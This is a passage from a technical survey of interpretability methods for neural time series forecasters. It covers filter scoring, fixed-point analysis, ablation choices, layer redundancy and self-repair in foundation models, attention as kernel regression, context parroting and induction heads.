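The coefficient K(t, j) combines how strongly input j entered the state, how much of it remains at time t and how the state is mapped to the output. The model then converts the coefficients into positive weights that sum to one, so the weights no longer show whether an input raises or lowers the output. The coefficients also depend on the inputs through Δ, so, like GATSM's contributions, they do not show what would happen if an input changed.

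### Scoring and removing filters

A convolutional filter responds at every position along the series, so a score for the filter has to combine many responses. Siddiqui, Mercier and colleagues (2018), in *TSViz*, add up the absolute gradients:

influence of filter j = Σₜ |∂output / ∂zⱼ(t)|

Here zⱼ(t) is the filter's response at position t. The score measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the filter, which need not match the effect of removing it. To check, they took a forecaster of internet traffic with three convolutional layers and set the weights of one filter at a time to zero, without retraining. The MSE rose as follows:

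| Layer | Least influential filter removed | Most influential filter removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 222% |
| 2 | 0.00% | 381% |
| 3 | 0.00% | 8,002% |

The scores clearly separate the extremes, but the test doesn't show whether they rank the filters in between correctly. Setting a filter to zero also shifts the average forecast, which exaggerates the filter's importance. In the most extreme case, the MSE was 0.130 and the mean absolute error was 0.248. A constant shift cannot be larger than the mean absolute error, so it contributes at most 0.248², or about 0.062, to the MSE. More than half of the damage is therefore a real loss of information about the series.

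When a classifier outputs a single probability p, the gradient-based score of every filter contains the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.001 at p = 0.999. This factor doesn't change how the filters rank within one prediction, but it gives the most confident predictions almost no weight when scores are averaged over many predictions.

Gradients were also misleading about the forecaster's two input channels, the traffic series and its step-by-step changes. Most filters responded mainly to the series. But when Siddiqui and colleagues searched for small alterations to the input that would move the forecast, they shifted it from −0.98 to −0.28 mostly by altering the second channel. A user with only the gradients might have dropped that channel as unimportant. The altered inputs are artificial, though, because the step-by-step changes no longer match the series.

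### What EEG filters respond to

Filters are easier to interpret when the data have a known structure. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and researchers already describe it by frequency and location. *EEGNet* (Lawhern, Solon and colleagues, 2016) presents a small network built around this description. Temporal filters slide along each electrode's signal and pick out frequencies. Spatial filters then combine the filtered signals, with one weight per electrode. Each spatial filter receives the output of only one temporal filter, so a user can plot the spatial filter's weights as a scalp map for one frequency band.

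In a network trained on one person's imagined movements, four of the eight temporal filters had three cycles in a quarter of a second, or about 12 Hz. Another had eight cycles, or about 32 Hz. Many of the scalp maps for the 12 Hz filters resembled those of an established EEG algorithm, with correlations of up to 0.93.

Lawhern and colleagues also removed filters from a network trained to detect from EEG when a person saw a target image. The network had four temporal filters, each with one spatial filter. Filter 4 responded about 350 milliseconds after the image, which fits the P300, a brain response to rare targets. Filter 1 showed activity over the left motor cortex, probably because participants pressed a button for each target, most of them with the right hand. The network may therefore be partly detecting the hand movement, which matters to a user who wants to detect recognition without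 a button press.

Accuracy here is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network scores a random target above a random non-target. On the one data split tested, the intact network had an AUC of 0.905. Removing filter 3 lowered the AUC by 0.014 and removing filter 4 lowered it by 0.031, but removing both lowered it by 0.085, almost twice the sum. With only filter 4, the network still reached 0.864, and with only the other three filters it reached 0.875. Removing just one filter at a time would have made each look nearly dispensable, because the others can partly replace it.

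Designers can reduce such overlap by forcing each filter to be symmetric in time, as *PRISM* (2025) does. Its filters responded to narrower frequency bands and covered the range of frequencies with less redundancy. The constraint caused no consistent loss of accuracy across 29 classification datasets.

### Fixed points as a mechanism

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, explained recurrent networks without assigning roles to single units. The state x of a network with 1,000 units is a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. While the input stays constant, the weights determine how this point moves:

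dx/dt = F(x)

The network is at rest wherever F(x) = 0. To find these fixed points, Sussillo and Barak start from many states that the network visits in use and minimise

q(x) = ½ |F(x)|²

which is half the squared speed. Close to a fixed point x*, a small displacement δ changes approximately as dδ/dt = F′(x*) δ, where F′ is the matrix of partial derivatives. Its eigenvalues show whether the displacement shrinks or grows in each direction. If it shrinks in every direction, the fixed point is an attractor and the network settles there. If it grows in some directions and shrinks in others, the fixed point is a saddle, comparable to a mountain pass between two valleys.

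One of Sussillo and Barak's networks had 1,000 units and three inputs, each of which occasionally sent a pulse of +1 or −1. The network had to remember the sign of the last pulse on each input, which makes eight possible memories. The search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each memory, and most of the others were saddles with a single unstable direction. To test whether the saddles control switching between memories, Sussillo and Barak increased the strength of one pulse from 0 to 1. As the pulse got stronger, the network's state came closer to a saddle before returning to the old memory, until the pulse was strong enough to move it past the saddle to the new one.

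This network's fixed points explain why a memory lasts between pulses and why a weak pulse fails to change it. They also predict how the network will respond to pulse strengths it never received in training. A linear probe could read the three signs from the network, and ablation could identify units it relies on, but neither would explain why the memory lasts or withstands weak pulses.

In a network that generated sine waves at 51 frequencies, the eigenvalues at the fixed points closely predicted the frequency of each wave. Another network had to average the last two pulses it received, and it stored them on a nearly flat surface of states that change very slowly. Sussillo and Barak replaced this network with a series of linear approximations around the slow states. The replacement stored a new pulse accurately (mean squared error 0.0067) but moved the previous pulse into its new place less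 accurately (0.074).

An explanation based on fixed points may also still hold after retraining. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey, describes evidence that networks trained on the same task share the same arrangement of fixed points even when their weights differ widely. "Cell 4", by contrast, refers to one cell in one trained network, and after another training run a different cell may represent snow.

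These tasks were deliberately simple, and Sussillo and Barak left open whether the method would work on more complex ones. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues later applied it to networks that classify the sentiment of texts. River forecasting is difficult for this method because the fixed points change with the weather every day. A researcher could hold the input constant at values for a cold, dry day and look for slow states. If the LSTM has learned how a snowpack works, these states should form a continuous line, with one for each amount of snow, and on a warm day the state should move along that line towards no snow.

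## Removing whole layers and feed-forward blocks

Setting a filter to zero in a trained convolutional network is one form of ablation. In a transformer, the same operation can switch off anything from a single attention head to an entire layer. If E is the network's average error on test data, the effect of removing component c is

effect(c) = E(without c) − E(with c)

A clearly positive effect means that the network relies on c, but an effect near zero may only mean that another component duplicates c or makes up for its loss. The result also depends on what replaces c's output, since later layers still have to receive something in its place.

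### What replaces the component

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. In a transformer, this deletes the component's term from the residual stream, and deleting all of a layer's terms skips the layer. Mean ablation instead uses the component's average output over a reference dataset, and resample ablation uses its output on another input. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, mean and resample ablation remove only the information that varies across the dataset and keep whatever is constant.

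Removing the constant part of a block's output can disrupt later layers. Suppose an FFN always adds about 5 to one entry of the stream, with a standard deviation of 1. During training, the later layers received only values near 5 there. Zero ablation gives them a value near 0 instead, which they were not trained to handle. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes how, in language models, setting an irrelevant component to zero can disrupt relevant components in later layers, which makes the irrelevant one look important.

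A simple case shows how much the choice can change the score. Let the component's output a have mean μ = 5 and standard deviation σ = 1, and let it go straight into a forecast that is otherwise exact. Replacing a with r causes an error of a − r, so the MSE rises by

zero: σ² + μ² = 26

mean: σ² = 1

resample: 2σ² = 2

Resampling costs twice as much as the mean because it supplies a specific wrong value, such as Sunday's output on a Monday.

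Mean ablation does not always do the least damage in a real network, though. If a component outputs 1 on weekdays and −1 at weekends, its average of about 0.43 is also a value that later layers never received in training. In convolutional image classifiers, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zeros did significantly less damage than averages. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, search for the constant that damages the network least. On the data used for the search, the best constant does no more damage than zero or the mean. Most of the time series experiments below use zero ablation, so some of the damage they measure may come from giving later layers unfamiliar values.

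### Components that can replace each other

No choice of replacement value solves the problem of duplicates. Suppose a network's output is

min(1, a + b), with a = b = 1

Suppose two parts of a network, a and b, both equal 1, and the output is min(1, a + b), which is also 1. Setting either part to 0 leaves the output at 1, but setting both to 0 reduces it to 0. Ablating one part at a time therefore gives each a score of 0, although together they produce the entire output. If the output is instead the product ab, removing either part reduces it to 0, so each part gets a score of 1 and the scores add up to twice the output.

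Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, conclude that a component's importance in such cases depends on which others are present. Researchers can account for this by removing components together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A network with 12 layers has 66 pairs of layers and 4,095 possible sets to remove, so researchers test only some of them, often runs of neighbouring layers.

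### Whole layers in five foundation models

Bao and colleagues applied zero ablation to Chronos, its patch-based relative Chronos-Bolt, Google's TimesFM 2.5, Datadog's Toto and Salesforce's Moirai. TimesFM 2.5 has 20 layers and the others have 12. The team tested mainly on GIFT-Eval, a forecasting benchmark with 144,000 series from seven domains. Chronos is slower than the other models, so they ablated it on a smaller benchmark of simulated chaotic systems.

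To compare layers at different depths, they measured how far each ablation changed the shape of the forecast. They ranked the values within the original forecast and within the ablated one, correlated the two sets of ranks, and subtracted the correlation ρ from 1:

Spearman distance = 1 − ρ

The distance between the forecasts 10, 14, 12 and 100, 140, 120 is 0, because their highs and lows come in the same order. A small distance therefore means the forecast kept its shape, but its level may be badly wrong. Bao and colleagues measured accuracy separately with MASE.

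In all five models, removing the middle layers did less damage than removing the first and last ones. The contrast was especially clear in an experiment on TimesFM 2.5 that removed all the attention heads of one layer but kept its FFN. Removing the first layer's heads raised MASE by 25% or more on almost every dataset. The colour scale of the paper's chart stops at 25%, so the increase may be much greater. Removing the eleventh layer's heads hardly changed MASE on almost every dataset.

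The dispensable parts are only roughly in the middle. In Toto, the third layer and the last three could most easily do without their heads. The last layer as a whole still mattered, which suggests that its FFN contributes more than its heads. Bao and colleagues also concluded that some of the models have important FFNs in their later layers.

The models differed most when they lost FFNs. Every model had at least one FFN that it could lose with little harm, but Chronos-Bolt kept its accuracy without half of its FFNs, while Toto and TimesFM 2.5 were much more sensitive. In a related test, Bao and colleagues removed FFNs together with heads they had selected as dispensable. Removing 29% of Toto's heads raised its MASE by 3.5%, and removing a single FFN as well brought the increase to 8.5%. Chronos-Bolt lost 28% of its heads and six FFNs, and its MASE rose by only 4.2% on average, although it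 improved on 27 of the 97 test sets and worsened by at least 5% on 38 or more.

Chronos-Bolt has a separate encoder and the other two do not, so architecture may explain the difference. But the models also differ in their training data. The only public checkpoints of Chronos and Chronos-Bolt that Bao and colleagues could find were pretrained on data that included GIFT-Eval, while the other three models had not trained on it. Chronos-Bolt may be less robust on unfamiliar series. The Chronos ablations on chaotic systems avoid this problem because standard pretraining data does not include those systems.

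All five models are also pre-norm, which may make layers more dispensable. Each component receives a normalised copy of the stream but adds its output to the stream itself. If the stream's vectors grow with depth, an addition of the same size changes them proportionally less. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compared a pre-norm language model with one that normalises after the addition, and removing shallow layers did more damage in the second. Bao and colleagues call the redundancies universal in their title, but their evidence does not cover networks that normalise after each addition, such as PatchTST.

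### Reading a forecast from the residual stream

Bao and colleagues also examined what the middle layers of Chronos do to the forecast while the network is intact. Chronos normally multiplies the final stream by an output matrix W_out and applies a softmax, which gives a probability for each bin of values. They applied the same step to the stream after every layer:

p(l) = softmax(H(l) W_out)

This gives a provisional forecast at each depth. They did this for 401 forecasting tasks and used entropy, −Σ p log p, to measure how spread out the probabilities were. Entropy is 0 when a single bin has all the probability and about 8.3 when 4,000 bins share it equally.

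After the first few layers, several candidate forecasts appeared, some of which did not connect with the end of the input series. In the middle layers, the probabilities spread over more bins, which raised the entropy. The last layer narrowed the candidates to one, whose main shape had been present since the first layer. Bao and colleagues also scored the forecasts that Chronos would give if it stopped after each layer, using 117 windows from chaotic systems. The forecasts did not improve over the middle layers.

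This projection assumes that a middle layer represents a forecast in the same directions as the last layer. Training fits W_out only to the final stream, so this isn't guaranteed. Suppose the stream has two entries and W_out uses only the first. A middle layer stores the height of last week's peak in the second entry, and the last layer copies it into the first. The projection would show no contribution from the middle layer, even though removing that layer would harm the forecast. Higher entropy in the middle layers could mean that the network represents several possible forecasts there, or only that W_out does not fit those layers.

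Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *The Few Govern the Many*, projected the middle layers of other forecasters and obtained outputs far from any plausible series. They took this as a sign that the first and last layers translate between the series and an internal representation. Bao and colleagues interpreted the blur in Chronos as indecision between candidates. We cannot tell from projection alone which interpretation is right, but training a separate linear probe for each layer would help, because the probes would not depend on W_out. The main evidence for redundancy in the middle layers is therefore the ablations, which require no assumption about how those layers represent a forecast.

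### Few-layer dominance

Qiu and colleagues approached redundancy by asking why larger forecasters often do no better than smaller ones. They built one family of models by adapting the language models GPT-2 and Qwen-3 to time series, and trained another from scratch with 85 million to 1.73 billion parameters. In the second family, the average MSE over all datasets rose from 0.229 for a 12-layer model to 0.254 for the largest 28-layer model.

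They then measured how much each layer changes the stream, both in distance and in direction:

distance(l) = ‖H(l) − H(l−1)‖

similarity(l) = H(l) · H(l−1) / (‖H(l)‖ ‖H(l−1)‖)

The second measure is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the layer leaves the direction unchanged. Most layers had a small distance and a high similarity, and in many of them the attention heads had nearly identical weights. Qiu and colleagues combined these observations into a score:

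importance(l) = (1 − R(l)) × (1 − s(l))

Here R(l) is a weighted average of the layer's similarity to the layers before it, and s(l) is the average similarity between its heads. Layers with the smallest distances score zero. Qiu and colleagues always kept the first and last layers, kept the highest-scoring layers between them, and then fine-tuned the shortened model.

When Qiu and colleagues cut the largest model trained from scratch to 23% of its layers, its MSE fell from 0.254 to 0.231. In four published foundation models, Sundial, Chronos, Moirai and TimesFM, they kept about 27% of the layers on average. With both versions fine-tuned, the shortened models matched or beat the full ones in nearly every comparison. They call this few-layer dominance, meaning that a few layers are important and most are redundant.

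The experiments support a narrower claim, that a few layers are enough after fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, the shortened version of OFA, a forecaster built on GPT-2, had an MSE of 0.627 on a transformer-temperature dataset, compared with 0.430 for the original. On electricity data the figures were 0.223 and 0.169. The original network therefore relied on some of the layers that Qiu and colleagues removed.

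It is also unclear how much the choice of layers matters. As a control, Qiu and colleagues took three models and kept as many layers in each as their selection method had, but chose them at random. For OFA, the average MSE over five datasets was 0.329 with the selected layers, 0.343 with random layers and 0.348 with all layers. Random layers also beat the full network in one of the other two models. The selected layers were best in all three, but much of the benefit seems to come from having fewer layers, regardless of which ones are kept.

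*Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) notes, in a review of work on language and vision models, that a layer is not necessarily redundant just because its output is very similar to its input. If a layer changes the stream from (100, 0) to (100, 10), the cosine similarity is 0.995, but a later layer that uses only the second entry gets all its information from that change.

Luc, Lemonnier and Redko (2026), in *Sustainability of TSFM Deployment and Pretraining*, tested cosine similarity by removing layers from Chronos-2, a newer 12-layer Chronos model, without retraining. Their skill score is the percentage by which the model's MASE is lower than that of repeating the last season, so a negative score means that the model does worse than this simple rule. On six datasets, they found:

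| Layers removed | Cosine similarity | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.6% |
| Seventh | 0.963 | 10.2% |
| Sixth | 0.954 | 9.2% |
| Twelfth (last) | 0.576 | −47.3% |
| Second to seventh together | 0.946 to 0.963 | −69.9% |

The similarity correctly separated the last layer from the sixth and seventh, but it did not predict the effect of removing six similar-looking layers at once. Removing the sixth or seventh layer alone does almost no harm, but both belong to a group that the model needs. This fits the min(1, a + b) example, though Luc and colleagues did not remove the other four layers one at a time. The layers may also make small, different changes that add up, so that removing six of them leaves the stream far from anything the later layers received in training.

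Redundant layers also do not explain on their own why larger models fail to improve. *Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026) used one training recipe for five forecasters, ranging from 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters, and each was better than the next smaller one. The failure to improve with size therefore depends at least partly on training. The later version of Qiu and colleagues' paper, *Revealing Scaling Paradox in Large-scale Time Series Models*, makes the weaker claim that larger models do not always perform better. The Toto 2.0 models may still have dispensable layers, since language models have them and still improve with size.

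### Self-repair

In the min(1, a + b) example, b is the same whether or not a is present. In a real network, removing one layer changes the input of every later layer, and a later layer may then contribute more. Researchers call this self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair even after removing single attention heads, but the compensation was incomplete and varied from head to head.

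Self-repair could make ablation understate a layer's contribution in a network that forecasts electricity demand. Suppose an early layer adds 30 megawatts to the forecast of tomorrow's peak and a later layer adds 10. If the later layer adds 25 when the early one is removed, the forecast falls by only 15 megawatts, half of what the early layer contributed in the intact network.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that such compensation occurs because some later components always partly cancel an earlier one, not because the network responds to damage. Removing the earlier component leaves the later ones with nothing to cancel. For example, suppose one layer adds 30 megawatts to the peak and a later layer always subtracts a third of that. Removing the first layer also ends the subtraction, so the peak falls by 20 megawatts instead of 30, even though no other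 component has taken over its function.

To test this, Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal from an earlier component gradually instead of deleting it. They used four language models that had to judge statements true or false. A dose λ of 1 is the normal signal, 0 is a neutral one, and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. If a later component cancels a fixed share of the signal, its contribution should follow a straight line:

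contribution(λ) = own + γλ

A negative slope γ means the component opposes the signal. A component that switched on only after damage would give a bent line. Of the 81 later components that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the contributions at doses in between fairly well, explaining 65 to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. They chose components whose weights already linked them to words for true and false, so the proportions may not hold for whole networks.

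It is less clear whether time series forecasters repair themselves. Bao and colleagues compare their results to those of McGrath and colleagues, but their ablations measure the final forecast, which would look the same whether another layer duplicated the ablated one or compensated for its loss. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) had the same problem with foundation models for tabular data. Skipping a middle or late layer hardly affected the final accuracy, so the study also measured accuracy at intermediate layers. These measurements showed the models recovering from the loss of a middle or late layer, but not from the loss of an early one. A similar test on a forecaster would record the term that each remaining layer adds to the stream, with and without the ablated layer. If the terms stay the same, the information was already duplicated. If they change to offset the loss, the later layers are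 compensating, and varying the dose could then test whether they were already cancelling the signal before the ablation.

### Saying that a layer drives a forecast

In the example of the 18:00 demand peak, removing layer 3 hardly changed the forecast. The engineer can conclude only that the network doesn't need layer 3 for this forecast when every other layer is in place. Removing layer 4 as well would test whether the two layers carry the same information.

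A large effect can be just as misleading. Removing the first layer's heads from TimesFM 2.5 damages forecasts on almost every dataset, probably because all later layers depend on what those heads add to the stream. This would make the forecast worse at every hour, including the 18:00 peak, so the engineer would learn nothing specific about the peak. To claim that a layer drives the peak, the engineer would need to show that ablating it changes the peak much more than the other hours, preferably by replacing the layer's output with averages as well as with zeros.

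The average effect of removing a component across a benchmark is a poor guide to the effect on a single forecast, because a layer that looks dispensable on average may be essential for the one series the engineer cares about. When Bao and colleagues removed heads from Moirai, a few datasets accounted for much of the change in its overall score.

Averaging the loss over every order of removal, which is the idea behind SHAP, would not show whether a layer has a substitute. Each part of min(1, a + b) would get ½, but so would each part of (a + b)/2, where neither part can replace the other. The engineer needs separate results for removing the layer alone and removing it with others.

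## What individual attention heads do

The layer ablations removed 12 or 16 attention heads at a time, so they don't show what any single head does. The easiest way to examine one head is to plot its attention weights, but researchers have disputed since 2019, at first for networks that classify text, whether such weights explain a network's output. If the head in layer 2 of the demand forecaster puts 80% of its weight on last Tuesday evening, the forecast peak may not come from that evening.

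### Do attention weights explain a prediction?

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, examined LSTMs that process a text in both directions and combine the hidden states with one attention layer. They argued that if the attention weights explain a prediction, they should rank the words roughly as other importance measures do, and different weights should give a different prediction. Neither expectation held consistently. The rank correlation between weights and gradients averaged about 0.4 on film reviews and only about 0.1 on posts from two newsgroups. In one negative review, the weights highlighted the word "waste", but Jain and Wallace found other weights that highlighted "was" and left the prediction unchanged.

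The LSTM probably causes much of the mismatch, because it mixes each word with its neighbours before attention. With a simpler encoder that processes every word separately, the average correlation was at least 0.65 on all seven text classification datasets. *What went wrong and when?* (2020) describes the same problem in recurrent time series models.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted that the correlations were weak but rejected the argument from alternative weights. Such weights show only that the network could have reached its answer in another way. Jain and Wallace had also searched for them separately for each text, without checking whether any trained network would compute them. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained networks to make the same predictions with different attention weights. They gave both sets of weights to a simple network that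 processes each word alone. On hospital notes from patients with and without diabetes, this network had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.753 with the original weights, 0.503 with the alternative ones and 0.404 with equal weights. The original weights were clearly better than the alternative ones on three of four datasets, so they contain information about which words matter.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained LSTMs with equal attention weights from the start. On two news datasets the F1 score fell by less than 0.01, and they concluded that attention weights cannot explain much when the network does not need them. Some forecasting models do not need them either. In *Why Attention Fails*, Liang, Zhu and Sun (2025) trained PatchTST and iTransformer with equal weights on all tokens, and the error was about the same on most datasets. They also blended the weights of a trained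 model with equal weights and noise, which hardly changed the error. Kim and Kim, by contrast, found that trained PatchTST models relied on attention. Both results can be right if a trained network needs the average that attention adds to the stream but not the particular weights.

Other evidence from time series is mixed. *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (2021) found a mismatch between attention weights and the importance of inputs. In *Learning Temporal Saliency for Time Series Forecasting with Cross-Scale Attention* (2025), PatchTST's weights roughly followed the important time steps, while iTransformer's did not. This is unsurprising, because iTransformer's attention compares whole variables and has no weights for time steps.

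*CVTA* (2026), a paper on a forecaster for irregularly sampled series, presents evidence that attention weights show which variables matter to the forecast. Setting the weights of the three most attended variables to zero raised the error, while doing the same for the three least attended had almost no effect. The second result was nearly guaranteed, because a variable with a weight of 0.001 adds almost nothing to the average, so removing its weight cannot change much. The variable could still affect the forecast by another route, and the only way to test that is to change its data.

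*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions the use of attention weights to find which inputs matter, since attribution methods exist for that purpose. The weights are more useful for learning what a head does, because they are part of its computation. Kadem and Zheng recommend using them to form hypotheses, then testing these by intervening on the head.

### Attention as kernel regression

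Bao and colleagues start from a known link between attention and an older statistical method, kernel regression. Kernel regression can forecast tomorrow's electricity demand by averaging the demand on past days, with more weight on days whose temperature was close to tomorrow's. The kernel is the curve that sets how fast the weight falls as the temperature difference grows. A narrow kernel includes only days within a degree or so of tomorrow's temperature, while a wide one averages most of the year.

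An attention head also outputs a weighted average. For a forecast step with query q, and past tokens with keys kᵢ and values vᵢ,

output = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

The values here are vectors that the network computes from the past tokens, not the measurements themselves. The link to kernels comes from rewriting the product of query and key in terms of the distance between them:

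q · kᵢ = ½ (|q|² + |kᵢ|² − |q − kᵢ|²)

The term |q|² is the same for every token, so it cancels when the weights are scaled to sum to one. If all keys have the same length, |kᵢ|² cancels too, which leaves

wᵢ ∝ exp(−|q − kᵢ|² / (2√d))

This is a Gaussian kernel, or bell curve. Tokens whose keys are close to the query get most of the weight.

This result does not hold when keys have different lengths. Suppose d = 1, the query is 1, and two tokens have keys 1 and 3. The first key matches the query exactly, so a kernel would give it more weight. But the products of query and key are 1 and 3, so the softmax gives the second token e³/(e + e³), or 88% of the weight. Some transformers normalise their keys to prevent this, but Bao and colleagues consider equal lengths unrealistic without that step.

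They therefore derived a version that allows for different lengths. If W_Q and W_K are the matrices that produce queries and keys, the head's scores depend only on their combination:

M = W_Q W_Kᵀ / √d = U S Vᵀ

The right-hand side is the singular value decomposition. U and V rotate the vectors, and S contains the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which are never negative. Let a be the rotated stream vector of the forecast step and bᵢ that of past token i. The score is then Σⱼ σⱼaⱼbᵢⱼ, so the head compares the two vectors one direction at a time, and σⱼ sets how much direction j counts. The same rewriting as before gives

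wᵢ ∝ exp(½ Σⱼ σⱼbᵢⱼ²) × exp(−½ Σⱼ σⱼ(aⱼ − bᵢⱼ)²)

The second factor is again a Gaussian kernel, with a width of 1/√σⱼ in direction j. A difference of 1 between the vectors in that direction multiplies the weight by 0.007 if σⱼ is 10 and by 0.95 if σⱼ is 0.1, so large singular values make a head selective. The first factor, which Bao and colleagues call the tilt, gives more weight to tokens with large entries in directions with large singular values, whether or not the tokens resemble the query. In the example with keys 1 and 3, the tilt outweighs the kernel.

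Bao and colleagues also proved that attention concentrates on one token when that token's score has a clear lead. If there are C past tokens and the best one leads the next by γ, then

1 − w(best) ≤ (C − 1) exp(−γ)

With 512 tokens, if the top token's attention score leads every other score by at least 10, the other tokens together get at most 2.3% of the weight. With a lead of 5, the bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. The full result relates the lead to the largest singular values, but only if the query and key are well aligned in the corresponding directions, and that alignment depends on the data.

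### Context parroting

A head with a very narrow kernel can pick out one past moment, and a forecaster can use that to copy. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, describe a forecasting strategy that Chronos often seems to follow on chaotic systems, where small differences grow quickly. They turned it into a simple algorithm with no neural network:

1. Take the last D points of the series.
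2. Find the earlier stretch of D points that is closest to them.
3. Copy the points that followed that stretch, and repeat them if the forecast has to be longer.

For the series 2, 5, 9, 4, 2, 5 and D = 2, the closest earlier stretch is the opening 2, 5, so the forecast is 9, 4, 2, 5.

On 135 simulated chaotic systems, given 512 past points, this copying algorithm had a lower average error than all six foundation models in the comparison, including Chronos, Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM 2.0. Copying works there because such systems often return close to an earlier state and then follow a similar path for a while. Chronos was the most accurate of the transformers, which Zhang and Gilpin attribute to its tendency to copy from its input.

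Copying fails when the same shape can have different continuations. Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, gave Chronos a sine wave whose swings first grew and then shrank. The last cycle resembled an early one that was followed by larger swings, so copying made the forecast worse. Chronos-Bolt relied mainly on recent history and did much better. When the series had no growing part to copy, Chronos could continue the shrinking to some extent.

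### Sharp and diffuse heads

Bao and colleagues looked for the heads responsible for parroting in Chronos's cross-attention, through which each forecast step receives information from the past series. They used entropy to measure how spread out each head's attention weights were, and they call low-entropy heads sharp and high-entropy heads diffuse.

In some sharp heads, the attention weights form a diagonal line when plotted against time. If the current stretch resembles one that ended 100 steps ago, the head attends to the step 100 back, and the attended step moves forward with the forecast. One would expect this pattern from a head that copies. A diffuse head averages over much of the past, which smooths out the details it would need to copy.

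Bao and colleagues then removed heads by zero ablation. Chronos still copied stretches of its history after they removed 32% of the heads, starting with the most diffuse, but its forecasts lost their structure when they removed a single sharp head, head 10 in layer 4.

The evidence for this contrast is a set of example forecasts, so we don't know how often it holds. A broken forecast also doesn't prove that the head did the copying, because removing the head may have disrupted later layers that do it. Removing many diffuse heads in the same way did no such damage, which provides a partial control, but those heads may add less to the residual stream than the sharp head does. Mean ablation of the sharp head would be a better test.

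A head can attend sharply without copying. In a small version of Chronos-Bolt, Bao and colleagues found many heads that attended to one fixed point at every forecast step. Several attended to the same patch, apparently the start of the stretch to be copied. Others attended to an extra token, which contains no measurements, at the end of the series. The heads with a diagonal pattern attended more diffusely than those in Chronos.

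### Induction heads in Chronos

Language models have induction heads, which do something similar with words. After the sequence A, B, …, A, an induction head finds the earlier A and raises the probability of B. Zhang and Gilpin suggest that several induction heads working together could produce context parroting, since parroting requires matching a whole stretch rather than one token. This might also explain why language models adapt to forecasting so easily.

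Bao and colleagues tested Chronos for induction heads with a method from research on language models. They drew 32 random tokens from the bins that Chronos uses most often, repeated the sequence four times and let the model continue it. Random tokens have no trend or cycle, so the model can predict the next one only from the repetition. They calculated two scores for each of the 144 cross-attention heads. The prefix-matching score is the head's average attention weight on the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. The copy score measures how strongly the head raises the correct next token, in standard deviations above the average for all tokens. They classified a head as an induction head if its prefix-matching score was at least 0.3 and its copy score was at least 2.

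Twelve heads (8.3%) qualified as induction heads and ten (6.9%) as sharp, but only two were both. If the two groups were unrelated, the expected overlap would be 0.8 heads, and an overlap of two or more would occur by chance about one time in five, so this is weak evidence for Bao and colleagues' claim that the overlap is better than random. With looser thresholds, 50 to 60% of the induction heads were also sharp, but still only about 20% of the sharp heads were induction heads.

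Most sharp heads fail a test for copying, although some appear to copy in real forecasts. Bao and colleagues suggest that forecasters may perform induction in a way this test does not measure. The test requires a head to find an exact repeat of a token in a random sequence, but measured series rarely repeat their values exactly. A head that compares the shape of several neighbouring points could copy a demand curve well and still fail on random tokens. A fairer test would repeat a smooth curve with small changes. It would also work on models that use patches, to which the random-token test does not transfer directly because patches do not come from a fixed vocabulary.

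### Removing heads by stable rank

Measuring entropy requires running the model on data. Bao and colleagues also looked for a way to choose dispensable heads from the weights alone, and used the stable rank of the query-key matrix:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / (largest σ)²

A head with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 103/100, or 1.03, so its comparisons depend almost entirely on one direction. A head with singular values 2, 2, 2 and 2 has a stable rank of 16/4, or 4, so its comparisons depend equally on four directions. Bao and colleagues suggest that heads with a high stable rank may be diffuse and smooth the series, while heads with a low stable rank can be more specialised. They therefore removed the heads with the highest stable rank first.

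Stable rank is only loosely related to sharpness. A head with a low stable rank can be very diffuse, because stable rank does not depend on the overall scale of the singular values. The singular values 10, 1, 1, 1 and 0.1, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 both give a stable rank of 1.03, but the kernel in the main direction is ten times as wide for the second set.

The number of heads to remove from a layer depends on its heads@1pp, the smallest number of heads it must keep for the model's error to stay within 1% of the original. TimesFM 2.5 has 16 heads per layer and a MASE of 0.733 on GIFT-Eval, so the limit is 0.740. If a layer can lose at most 13 heads without the error passing this limit, its heads@1pp is 3. The layers that could most easily lose all their heads also had the lowest heads@1pp.

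Bao and colleagues then reduced several of these layers at once, and in some cases removed FFNs as well:

| Model | Heads removed | FFNs removed | Rise in MASE | Rise in CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 2.5 | 28% | 2 | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Toto | 29% | 0 | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| Toto | 29% | 1 | 8.5% | 8.7% |
| Toto | 43% | 0 | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 28% | 6 | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 42% | 6 | 10.7% | 6.4% |

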